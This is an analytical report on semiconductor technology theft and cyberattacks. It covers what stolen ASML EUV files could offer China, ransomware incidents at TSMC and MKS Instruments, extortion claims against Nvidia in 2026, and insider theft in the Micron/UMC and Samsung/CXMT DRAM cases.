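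Service manuals explain how to take modules apart, align them and diagnose faults. They may be most valuable to people who want to maintain scanners rather than build them. Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology than EUV. Chinese fabs already keep older ASML scanners running with outside engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing installed machines at five Chinese chipmakers. If ASML's engineers could no longer service those machines, stolen manuals could help the fabs keep making AI chips.

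Stolen drawings are also more useful when the thief doesn't have access to the machine. A Chinese company can buy a DUV scanner and take it apart, so stolen DUV drawings mostly save it time. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Stolen EUV drawings would therefore contain much that a Chinese engineer could not learn by examining a machine.

Even a complete set of ASML's files would leave out much of the knowledge needed to build an EUV scanner. The company relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components. ASML knows what each component has to do, but often doesn't know how the supplier makes it.

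The mirrors in ASML's EUV scanners are the hardest part to copy. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss takes months to make them, in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML. Zeiss keeps its polishing and coating methods secret, so a thief would probably have to steal them from Zeiss itself.

Small defects in the mirrors are costly because the light bounces off one after another. If each surface reflects a fraction R of the light and there are n reflections, the fraction that reaches the wafer is

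F = R^n

Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light that hits them. After eleven reflections, a typical number for a scanner if the mask is included, about 2 per cent of the light is left. If someone copying the design makes mirrors that reflect 65 per cent, only about 0.9 per cent is left, so each wafer takes more than twice as long to expose.

A stronger light source could make up for this, but it is almost as hard to build. ASML's source fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius that gives off EUV light. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013, so ASML's files probably describe the source better than the mirrors. The German company Trumpf makes the laser.

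A thief could copy the finished design of an EUV machine but would still have to learn to build and run it. ASML had its own drawings throughout, yet it built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and chipmakers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. ASML spent much of that time finding out what failed in use and fixing it with its customers. A TSMC director described the two companies' engineers as "one team".

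An imitator would not need the full eighteen years, because ASML spent some of them on ideas that did not work, like fueling its light source with xenon before it settled on tin. But anyone can learn about the switch to tin from published research. Stolen files save time only to the extent that they contain lessons ASML never published, such as how it keeps tin from fouling the mirrors.

### China's EUV prototype

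In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists working on a secret Chinese project had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes that supports the work.

The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. The sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. Since 2019, China has offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

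The project then gathered parts by salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed. This work slowly recovers some of the knowledge that drawings would contain, as well as some that drawings would leave out.

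Reuters mentions no computer intrusion. This does not rule one out, because the project isolates its teams from one another and the sources may not have known where every document came from. But if hackers had supplied a full set of ASML's designs, the project would have had less reason to pay graduates to work out how parts fit together. Any stolen files probably supplemented what the engineers knew and what the team could learn from the parts.

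It is also unclear how much of this was theft. Engineers may use their general skills in a new job, but not an employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate when the knowledge is tacit. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these are difficult to enforce in China, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former employees. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had sued anyone involved in China's lithography programme. One China watcher suggested that the prototype was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). If so, better network security alone would not have prevented the failure.

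In December 2025 the machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the team had made it larger to increase its power. It lagged behind ASML's mainly because the researchers could not get mirrors like Zeiss's, which were also the hardest parts to learn from ASML's files. A Chinese institute in Changchun had supplied optics good enough for the prototype to work, but they still needed a lot of refinement.

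### What China could build by December 2026

By August 2026 the prototype had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Other Chinese groups were working on better light sources. A team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML light-source specialist, had a design that turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial machine requires roughly 5.5 per cent. A group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts with a different method, compared with about 600 for ASML's production sources.

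In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026) estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production (*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). At 15 watts, a scanner with optics as good as ASML's would need forty times as long to give each wafer the same dose of light. The source is also only one part of a scanner (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*).

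Announcements like this one may have political purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that China could be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. Another Korean professor pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

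The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale production only in the late 2030s. They judged that the 2025 prototype resembled the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The earlier dates are compatible with this forecast because a few working chips are much easier to make than a steady supply of profitable ones.

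That is a starting point based on one company's history. The forecasters say China might be faster because of factors such as espionage, recruitment and salvaged parts, or slower because of factors such as weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers. A complete EUV machine to take apart would probably help more than any of the known thefts. In June 2026 a rumour circulated that China had obtained one from ASML, but it was met with ridicule (Liu 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*).

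China has made more progress with immersion DUV scanners, which sharpen the image by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In July 2026 a source said Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing them for delivery to Chinese chipmakers that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML ships in a typical year.

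These scanners matter for AI because a fab can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. China has had many of ASML's DUV machines to study, and the new scanner reportedly prints features of about 28 nanometres in a single exposure. But the first units were going to fabs for testing, and the maker had not published their speed or accuracy. Many critical components still came from Japan, and late deliveries of parts had limited the year's output to about five machines. New export controls could cut off the Japanese parts even if Chinese engineers had every drawing they needed.

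## Ransomware and extortion against chip firms

Extortionists lock a chip firm's computers with ransomware, threaten to publish files they have copied, or both, and then demand money. Unlike spies, who want to go unnoticed, they want the firm to know it has been attacked. Locking computers can stop production, and an attacker can do this without knowing how to run a fab. Absorption, which limits what a thief can do with stolen process knowledge, therefore does not limit this kind of damage.

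### Why a virus spreads fast inside a fab

Most machines in a fab are controlled by ordinary computers, many of them running Windows. A machine may stay in use for twenty years, so its operating system is often old. In 2018 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company could not be sure that all its Windows 7 machines had the latest security patches, because patching required the equipment suppliers' help and could happen only during downtime, Ted Chen reported in the Taipei Times. The supplier has to check that a patch does not disrupt the software that runs the machine.

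Chipmakers compensate by separating the production network from the internet and often from the office network too. This keeps most malware out, but the machines inside constantly exchange recipes, measurements and wafer records with central servers, so they accept connections that a well-defended office computer would refuse. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* points out that malicious code spreads very quickly once it gets into the isolated network.

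Suppose each infected machine infects one more every ten minutes. The number of infected machines after t minutes is then

N = 2^(t/10)

which gives about 1,000 after 100 minutes and more than 16,000 after 140. The ten minutes are invented, but TSMC had installed tens of thousands of machines by 2018, and with growth like this a technician who takes two hours to recognise the problem is too late. Firewalls between plants can confine the infection to the plant where it began.

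### TSMC's shutdown in August 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, TSMC connected a new machine to its production network without first scanning it in isolation. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, a ransomware program that had spread around the world in May 2017. WannaCry searches the network for Windows computers with a particular flaw and copies itself onto them, without anyone having to open an attachment. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 17 months before the TSMC infection. TSMC's unpatched Windows 7 computers rebooted continuously, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virus shuts down TSMC factories impacting chip production*.

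The virus reached plants in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung. SupplyChainBrain's *iPhone Chipmaker Blames WannaCry Variant for Plant Closures* (2018) attributes the infection to a supplier that installed tainted software without scanning it. In its annual report, TSMC blames a mistake its own staff made during the installation. It adds that the machine arrived with the malware on it and admits that its firewalls failed to contain the spread. Wei denied that anyone had targeted the company. He said TSMC had received no ransom demand and that the virus had not encrypted any of its data.

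TSMC had recovered about 80 per cent of the affected machines by the afternoon of 5 August and the rest by the next day. Its 7-nanometre fabs, then its most advanced, took the longest.

CyCraft puts the total damage at $256 million, which probably comes from TSMC's first estimate. On 5 August, TSMC (2018) expected the virus to reduce the quarter's revenue by about 3 per cent. It had forecast revenue of $8.45 billion to $8.55 billion, and 3 per cent of the higher figure is $256.5 million. A day later, TSMC lowered the estimate to 2 per cent, or about $170 million. In October, TSMC (2018) reported that it had made up about 75 per cent of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. If the 2 per cent covers all the affected shipments, about $42 million of sales slipped into the following quarter. Revenue for the quarter was $8.49 billion, within the range TSMC had forecast before the virus.

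These figures measure delayed sales, most of which TSMC still made. TSMC recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million (about $85 million) in its accounts, about a third of CyCraft's figure. That loss was 1 per cent of the quarter's revenue, which matches the one-point fall in gross margin that the company had predicted.

### Security standards for fab equipment

TSMC responded with an automated system that prevents staff from installing unprotected machines, and with stronger controls on traffic between machines and between fabs. It could not fix the machines' own software, which belongs to the equipment makers, so it helped draft a common specification, SEMI E187, which the chip industry association SEMI published in January 2022. E187 requires equipment makers to deliver machines with an operating system that still receives security updates, protected network connections, defences against malware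 and logs that the fab can monitor. A companion standard, SEMI E188, covers keeping malware off equipment during delivery and servicing, the route by which the virus reached TSMC.

Chipmakers enforce both standards through purchase contracts because neither is a law, so a large customer like TSMC has more influence than a small fab. The standards also do little for machines that fabs already own. Even a machine that met E187 on delivery will probably outlast its operating system's support period, after which the fab again depends on the supplier for an upgrade.

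### The 2023 attack on MKS Instruments

A chipmaker with a well-protected network can still lose production time when criminals attack a supplier. The American company MKS Instruments produces pressure gauges, gas-flow controllers and power supplies that equipment makers build into etching and deposition machines. On 3 February 2023 it discovered ransomware on its systems and suspended work at some factories. Its vacuum and photonics divisions had trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing customers' equipment. At the end of the month, MKS estimated that the attack would reduce its first-quarter revenue by at least $200 million.

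Applied Materials had already warned investors that a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier would reduce its sales by about $250 million in the quarter to the end of April, roughly 4 per cent of the sales it expected. It did not name the supplier, but press reports identified it as MKS. A missing power supply can hold up a machine worth several million dollars, so an outage at a small supplier can cost a customer more than it costs the supplier. Adding the two companies' estimates would double-count some revenue, because the price of Applied's delayed machines includes MKS's parts. Both estimates also covered a single quarter, and much of the revenue arrived later, once MKS could ship again.

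### What a stoppage would do to the supply of AI chips

TSMC makes most of the accelerators that American AI companies use. An attack that stopped its advanced fabs would delay chips for the United States and its allies while Chinese fabs kept working. A rival state could use such an attack to narrow a gap in computing power.

The 2018 shutdown suggests that a short stoppage would have little effect. Two per cent of a quarter's revenue is less than two days of TSMC's output. A fab that stops for three days and never catches up loses 0.8 per cent of a year's production, and one that stops for thirty days loses about 8 per cent. Actual losses could be higher, because some production steps must follow each other within hours and wafers that wait too long may be ruined. A replacement wafer takes about three months to make. Catching up would also be harder for a fab already running at full capacity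 than it was for TSMC in 2018.

An outage at an equipment maker takes longer to affect chip supply than one at a fab. Fabs keep producing with the machines they have, and supply suffers later, when new production lines open behind schedule. The effects are also hard to confine to one country. Applied Materials, which MKS supplies, also sells to Chinese fabs, so the attack on MKS may have delayed some new capacity in China as well as elsewhere.

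The TSMC infection was an accident and the attack on MKS looks like ordinary crime, so neither was a known attempt by a state to restrict a rival's chip supply. China would have reasons to hesitate before such an attack, since its companies buy many ordinary chips from TSMC and the attack would reveal access that its spies might prefer to keep. Those reasons might matter less in a war over Taiwan. The Chimera intruders controlled central password servers at a Taiwanese chip firm for months, and they could have used that access to lock the firm's office computers as well as to copy its files.

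### The 2026 cases

The extortion cases of 2026 mainly concern stolen data. Advantest, the Japanese maker of chip testers, suffered a ransomware attack in February. In October it began telling people that the hackers had stolen their personal information from its servers (Kovacs, 2026, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*). The confirmed theft would not help anyone build a tester. But these notices began eight months after the attack, so outsiders can infer little from a company's early silence about its data.

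Analog Devices, an American maker of chips for industry, cars and telecoms, discovered an intrusion on 23 June. It confirmed that the intruders had copied files but did not disclose what was in them (Antipov, 2026, *Чиповый гигант Analog Devices долго молчал о взломе*). The company said its operations had continued normally and it had seen no sign of anyone publishing the files or using them for fraud. A group called ExfilSquad separately claimed to have taken 570,000 records. Reports of a second incident surfaced on 26 July. Analog Devices treated them as unrelated to the June intrusion and was still assessing them in early August. By then the company's name was gone from the group's website. The security firm SOCRadar had found that ExfilSquad may have exaggerated or invented some of its other claims.

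In November a hacker offered 6.9 gigabytes of data on TSMC employees for 3 bitcoin, about $200,000, and said it included contact, identification and bank details. Four days later TSMC told the American securities regulator that stolen employee data matched records held by one of its cloud providers, according to *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider* (Greig, 2026). TSMC said that nobody had compromised its own systems and that the data was "unrelated to the company's operations or customer-related data". It did not respond to questions about the hacker's description. In 2023 the LockBit gang demanded $70 million from TSMC over files that came from Kinmax, one of its IT suppliers.

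Two groups then named Nvidia as a victim within about two weeks. The Gentlemen listed the company on its extortion site on 18 November without sample files. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at Cybernews, who expected "either misattributed data, or a small, relatively inconsequential breach". Nvidia said it was investigating an incident at an outside partner and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

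INC Ransom gave more evidence for its claim of 3 December. The group said it had about 650 gigabytes of data from Nvidia projects between 2019 and 2026, and gave the company 21 days to respond. It published 25 screenshots, some marked as confidential to Nvidia, and more than ten phone numbers that it said belonged to Nvidia executives and staff. InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026) lists the supposed contents, including parts lists, engineering drawings, test material, drivers, firmware, contracts, plans for data centres, and roadmaps covering Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

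Much of this describes servers and data centres. The firmware, for example, is for server circuit-board components such as the controller used to manage the machine remotely. The list does not mention chip layouts, TSMC's recipes or signing keys, although the broad heading "project documentation" could include some of them. Rasa Jurgutytė of Cybernews found references in the samples to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier that builds servers. Such a supplier would hold many files of this kind, so the data may have come from a partner's network even if every page is genuine. INC denies any connection with the earlier incidents. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления*, notes that the archive's origin remains unclear.

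*Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied INC's claim by 6 December. It also cites Nvidia's assurance that its own systems were unaffected, but Antipov points out that the company gave that assurance in November, about The Gentlemen. The headline of *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Nvidia's bosses as apparently not "that bothered". This suggests that the company has played the matter down, but doesn't show whether a supplier lost the files.

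### Whether stolen files reach other governments

A government that wants a chip firm's files may be able to buy them from a criminal, or download them if extortion fails and the criminal publishes them. INC could publish its stolen files around 24 December if it carries out its threat. Price may not be an obstacle, since the seller of the TSMC data wanted less than half the smallest signing bonus that China has offered to chip experts abroad. A list of TSMC's staff with their bank details could help a recruiter decide whom to approach. Faisal reports that INC is believed to operate from Russia or a neighbouring country. Russia's government also needs chip technology and could pressure criminals within its reach.

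Neither these cases nor the Lapsus$ leak of 2022 shows a government obtaining a chip firm's files in this way, though a buyer or downloader would leave few public traces. Criminals do reuse stolen data. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* analyses leaked chats that show the group using data from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey.

WannaCry shows that a leak can pass one state's secrets to another. It spread using an attack tool that, according to Microsoft, had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. An anonymous group published the tool in April 2017, and the American government later blamed North Korea for building WannaCry with it. Unlike attack code, which works for anyone who can run it, a parts list or server drawing is useful only to someone with the factories and suppliers to act on it. Criminals also copy whatever they can reach,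 which may not be what a foreign engineer needs. If INC's files are genuine, their more immediate use would be to find weaknesses in the data centres where Nvidia's chips run.

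## Insider theft at Micron, Samsung and TSMC

Employees of Micron, Samsung and TSMC took process knowledge for making chips at a particular node. A rival fab could use this more directly than the staff records and server drawings that the extortionists of 2026 mostly copied. These cases went to court, so the evidence includes admissions and sworn testimony as well as company statements. In the Micron and Samsung cases, outsiders can also see what the alleged recipient later produced.

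Both cases concern DRAM, the main working memory in computers. HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, so a country that cannot make good DRAM cannot make HBM either. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. When a manufacturer shrinks the cells, each capacitor takes up less of the wafer but must still hold a detectable charge, so it has to be taller and thinner. The fab etches billions of deep, narrow holes and lines them with films a few atoms thick. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have long dominated the market because few others can do this at a good yield.

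Copied DRAM is also easier to sell than most other copied chips. Manufacturers build DRAM to common standards, so a computer maker can replace one brand with another. A firm that learned to make standard DRAM cheaply would soon find customers, unlike one that copied NXP's radar chips.

### From Micron to UMC

In 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, contracted the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop DRAM technology. UMC made logic chips, which process data, and had no DRAM business. It hired people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory maker.

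The most reliable account of what followed is what UMC admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2020, which the U.S. Department of Justice summarised in *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. UMC made one of the recruits, Stephen Chen, a senior vice president and put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. He hired two more people from Micron, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, which let staff keep using the files without the IT department noticing.

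Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. Design rules set the minimum width and spacing of features in a layout. A manufacturer works them out by printing test patterns and measuring which ones fail, so a rival's rules can replace much of this testing. This is a rare documented case of someone using stolen process knowledge, although it happened at UMC and the admission covers only one file. Micron alleged in a civil suit that about 900 files had been taken (Brown and Lim, 2018, *SinoTech*).

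When Taiwanese authorities searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. Investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. Someone had reformatted the other's hard drive and concealed it. In the same month, Stephen Chen became president of Jinhua and took charge of its memory factory, bringing what he had learned at Micron and UMC, whether or not he also brought files.

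### The ban on sales to Jinhua

At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, which amounted to a ban on American sales to it. *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) explains that Jinhua was close to completing a large DRAM plant, probably with technology of American origin. The department argued that the extra production threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. It was concerned that a subsidised competitor would flood the memory market, and did not mention AI. The ban was in effect a way to stop a company profiting from suspected theft before any court had ruled on it.

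Jinhua had built a $6 billion plant and was preparing for full-scale production, according to the South China Morning Post's *The chip maker caught in US assault on China's tech ambitions*. The ban cut off machines that the company had yet to receive, but it felt the loss of foreign equipment makers' engineers sooner. These engineers had been on site to install and adjust the machines, and they left so abruptly that many Jinhua employees learned of it only afterwards. "They didn't even give us time to say goodbye," one person said in Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Without the supplier's engineers, a fab may be able to run a new etching machine but has no one to call when its results drift.

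UMC then began to pull its engineers off the project, first moving about 140 of the roughly 300 to other work, according to Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture*. By early 2019 UMC had dissolved its DRAM team, and more than 200 of the engineers it had sent to Jinhua were back in Taiwan, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

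Jinhua's imported materials were the last to run out. A Financial Times report reprinted by BusinessDay said that Jinhua was using them up and would have to stop production by March 2019. A fab consumes specialised gases, light-sensitive chemicals and polishing fluids every day, and one missing chemical can halt a whole line.

One person close to the companies told the newspaper that the companies had "come farther in ramping up yield" than outsiders gave them credit for. The source had an interest in the project's reputation, but if the remark is accurate, the engineers were making progress when the ban took effect. Jinhua's failure is weak evidence of how good its knowledge was, wherever it came from, because even a fab with perfect recipes would have stopped without materials, spare parts and service engineers.

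The ban also cost American firms sales. Applied Materials had counted on "meaningful" sales to Jinhua, and its chief financial officer said that sales of its chipmaking systems would have risen from the previous quarter without the restriction. The American government could stop Jinhua so quickly because Jinhua needed so much equipment from Applied Materials and its competitors, so a Chinese fab that used more Chinese machines would be less exposed to such a ban.

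### UMC's guilty plea and Jinhua's acquittal

An American grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and the three former Micron employees in September 2018. On 28 October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. In return, prosecutors dropped the more serious allegations, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage, as UMC (2020) stressed in its announcement. UMC paid a $60 million fine, the second largest in an American criminal trade-secret case. It also accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua.

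The Deputy Attorney General, Jeffrey Rosen, said UMC had stolen the secrets so that China could become self-sufficient in memory "without spending its own time or money to earn it". The part about money is hard to reconcile with a $6 billion factory. Stolen design rules may save years of experiments, but a company using them still has to pay for the building, the machines and months of trial production.

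In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty of economic espionage and the other charges. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, she concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, which had allegedly reached it through UMC. Two months earlier, Micron and Jinhua had settled their own dispute and dropped their claims against each other. Micron had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the evidence, since Beijing had barred its chips from critical infrastructure in May 2023.

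UMC's plea and Jinhua's acquittal are compatible. UMC admitted that it possessed a stolen secret and that an employee had used one. Even with UMC's help, prosecutors could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua had also knowingly obtained the secrets. UMC's employees therefore took Micron's process knowledge, but it is inaccurate to say that Jinhua stole it.

The acquittal came more than five years after the ban had emptied Jinhua's factory. To impose the ban, the Commerce Department had to judge only that Jinhua posed "a significant risk" to American security interests, and did not need to prove a crime. The government can therefore use the Entity List quickly enough to interrupt a project before it produces anything, but it can also destroy a company's business over a theft that it later fails to prove.

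### Samsung's recipe and the founding of CXMT

CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, began in Hefei in 2016, at about the same time as the Jinhua project. South Korean prosecutors accuse former Samsung employees of giving CXMT the process for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM. (In memory, the number roughly corresponds to half the distance between neighbouring lines in the cell array.) Samsung was the first company to develop the process and had spent 1.6 trillion won, a little over $1 billion, on it. Prosecutors charged ten people between 2024 and December 2025.

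The disputed document is a Process Recipe Plan, or PRP, which lists the steps a wafer goes through in the fab, in order, with the machine and conditions for each. According to documents prosecutors submitted to the court, CXMT's head of development, formerly of Samsung, drew up a plan called Project Hefei in August 2016. It called for obtaining Samsung's PRP in September 2016, recruiting key engineers in October, finishing research in July 2017 and producing 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*). If the plan is genuine and prosecutors have read it correctly, the theft was part of the business plan from the start.

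CXMT's Korean engineers had first tried to put together a recipe from memory, and their version had 536 steps. Prosecutors said at a hearing on 1 October that it grew to 615 after CXMT hired another person from Samsung (Lee, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). A fab cannot do without the 79 missing steps. If a recipe omits a cleaning step, for example, the engineers may see the damage only when they test the chips weeks later.

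A Samsung engineer surnamed Park had worked on the 18-nanometre process. Investigators say that in September 2016, before leaving Samsung, he copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. Chae (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, relays this from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, which reported that CXMT completed its 615-step recipe quickly after Park arrived and then hardly changed the order of the steps. Park may be the hire who preceded the change in Lee's account, although Lee describes that hire as a specialist in ion implantation, while Chae says Park designed the overall process.

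If the twelve pages of notes covered all 615 steps, each page held about 51, with room for only the name of each step and perhaps a machine or a key setting. The full etch recipe for a single step can contain dozens of values. The notes could give an experienced engineer the sequence of steps, which is the hardest part to reconstruct from memory, but the engineers would still have had to work out most of the settings on CXMT's own machines.

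The notebook was one of at least two copies. In 2022 the authorities linked Kim, CXMT's first head of development, to a separate leak of deposition equipment technology. On a server searched in that case, they found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's PRP. After Kim's arrest, Park complained to a colleague that he had told people not to take pictures. Park has since disappeared and is believed to be in China. Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

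CXMT offered its Korean recruits at least twice their previous pay after tax. Prosecutors say members of a later development team each received between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung paid. Paying ten engineers the full 3 billion won each would have cost less than 2 per cent of what Samsung spent developing the process.

The company tried to hide what it was doing. Executives used the code name Yellow Mountain for Samsung, and some Korean employees were hired through a fertiliser company. Security instructions told staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone who was arrested or barred from travelling was to send four hearts on WeChat. These precautions suggest that managers feared prosecution, though a foreign rival that recruits experts in a nationally protected technology might fear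 it even if no documents were stolen.

### What the South Korean courts have decided

The most important witness is Jeon, who worked at Samsung for 28 years and estimated the cost of equipping its factories. He joined CXMT in August 2016 and helped present Project Hefei to its executives. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison. It found that he had knowingly used leaked technology, but questioned whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets.

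Jeon denied everything at his first trial. During his appeal he apologised to Samsung and testified that he was "100 per cent" sure that CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. He had first argued that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but now said he thought that was impossible. On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years, partly because he had not taken part in development himself and partly because he was helping the court in the other defendants' trial.

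That help earned Jeon a shorter sentence, so his testimony needs corroboration. He was also poorly placed to recognise the recipe. He said he had worked with nothing more advanced than Samsung's 40-nanometre process and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one. He inferred the recipe's origin from CXMT's spending. In 2018 the company made a "one-pass" investment of 1.5 trillion won in equipment, which Jeon said no one would risk without a recipe that was certain to work.

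The strength of this inference depends on what "one-pass" means, and the Korean press defines it in two ways. Chae defines it as ordering all the machines for the company's target output at once, which would be reckless with an unproven process. Jin (2026), in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*, defines it as installing the minimum set of machines for each step to develop the process and make trial batches. A company might reasonably do that to find out whether its recipe works. The photographs in the presentation file are better evidence, because they show Samsung's document itself in the possession of a CXMT manager.

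Six of the ten defendants are being tried together. Most of those who deny the charges argue that they didn't know anyone had brought in Samsung's recipe illegally, and that Korean engineers had combined their experience and memories to develop CXMT's process. This defence has some merit, because general skill is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets, as it was with ASML's retired engineers in Shenzhen. But most people wouldn't remember 79 extra steps in the right order.

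The hearing on 3 December 2026 showed how hard it is to trace a process to one person. Prosecutors asked for ten years for the engineer responsible for lithography and seven for another defendant. A week earlier, they had asked for between three and fifteen years for the other four. The lithography engineer's lawyer argued that no email, message or USB record showed him receiving or editing any of the seven files. The lawyer added that, before the engineer joined, others already had material containing the equipment data for his step. In reply, Jeon testified that he knew of nobody else who had reviewed it. The other defendant's lawyer said his client had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 of the 615 steps, and that nobody had tested them in manufacturing. The court plans to give its verdict on 17 February 2027.

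Kim's case is also unsettled. An appeal court had sentenced him to six years in prison and fined him 200 million won, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Lee still gave the sentence as six years in October, but the headline of Yoo (2026), *'수십조원 피해' 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% "처벌 강화해야"*, gives six years and four months, which may be the result of the retrial. By early December 2026, courts had found that individuals leaked or used Samsung's technology, but CXMT itself was not among the defendants.

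### What CXMT went on to produce

Unlike Jinhua, CXMT became a real competitor. In 2023 it became the first company in China, and the fourth in the world, to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. Estimates of its share of the world DRAM market in 2026 range from about 5 per cent (Yoo) to 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware), perhaps because they cover different periods or because one measures revenue and the other chips.

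It did so about five years later than planned and seven years after Park allegedly filled his notebook. Project Hefei's target was 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. CXMT had been selling DRAM from a slightly larger node since about 2020, and some of what it took from Samsung may have gone into that, so the useful knowledge probably reached the market before 2023. Even with a list of the steps and people who had carried them out at Samsung, CXMT needed years to reach a good yield.

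In August 2026 Jeon told the court that CXMT had used the leaked technology to skip years of research (TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*). This may well be true, since Samsung needed years of research to reach 18 nanometres, but nobody can observe how long CXMT would have taken without the recipe. CXMT also had lawful sources. It has said that it built on technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and any company may hire experienced engineers for their skill.

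Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, and Yoo reports estimates of tens of trillions for the Korean economy. The 2024 figure looks high if it counts only sales lost to CXMT, because CXMT's total revenue that year was about 24 billion yuan, or some 4.6 trillion won. Even if all of CXMT's customers would otherwise have bought from Samsung rather than SK Hynix or Micron, the loss would have been smaller than the estimate. The figure could be right if CXMT's extra supply also lowered the price of Samsung's own chips. The estimate also assumes that CXMT would have sold little or nothing without the theft, which is disputed.

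### Why CXMT produced memory and Jinhua did not

The most obvious difference is that CXMT could keep its machines running. It was buying equipment on a large scale the year the Commerce Department cut off Jinhua, and it faced no comparable ban. When the United States restricted equipment for Chinese memory fabs in October 2022, it set the DRAM threshold at 18 nanometres, the node CXMT was about to put into mass production. By then CXMT had been installing machines for at least four years. It had service engineers' help when a new fab needs it most, and it could learn from its own mistakes.

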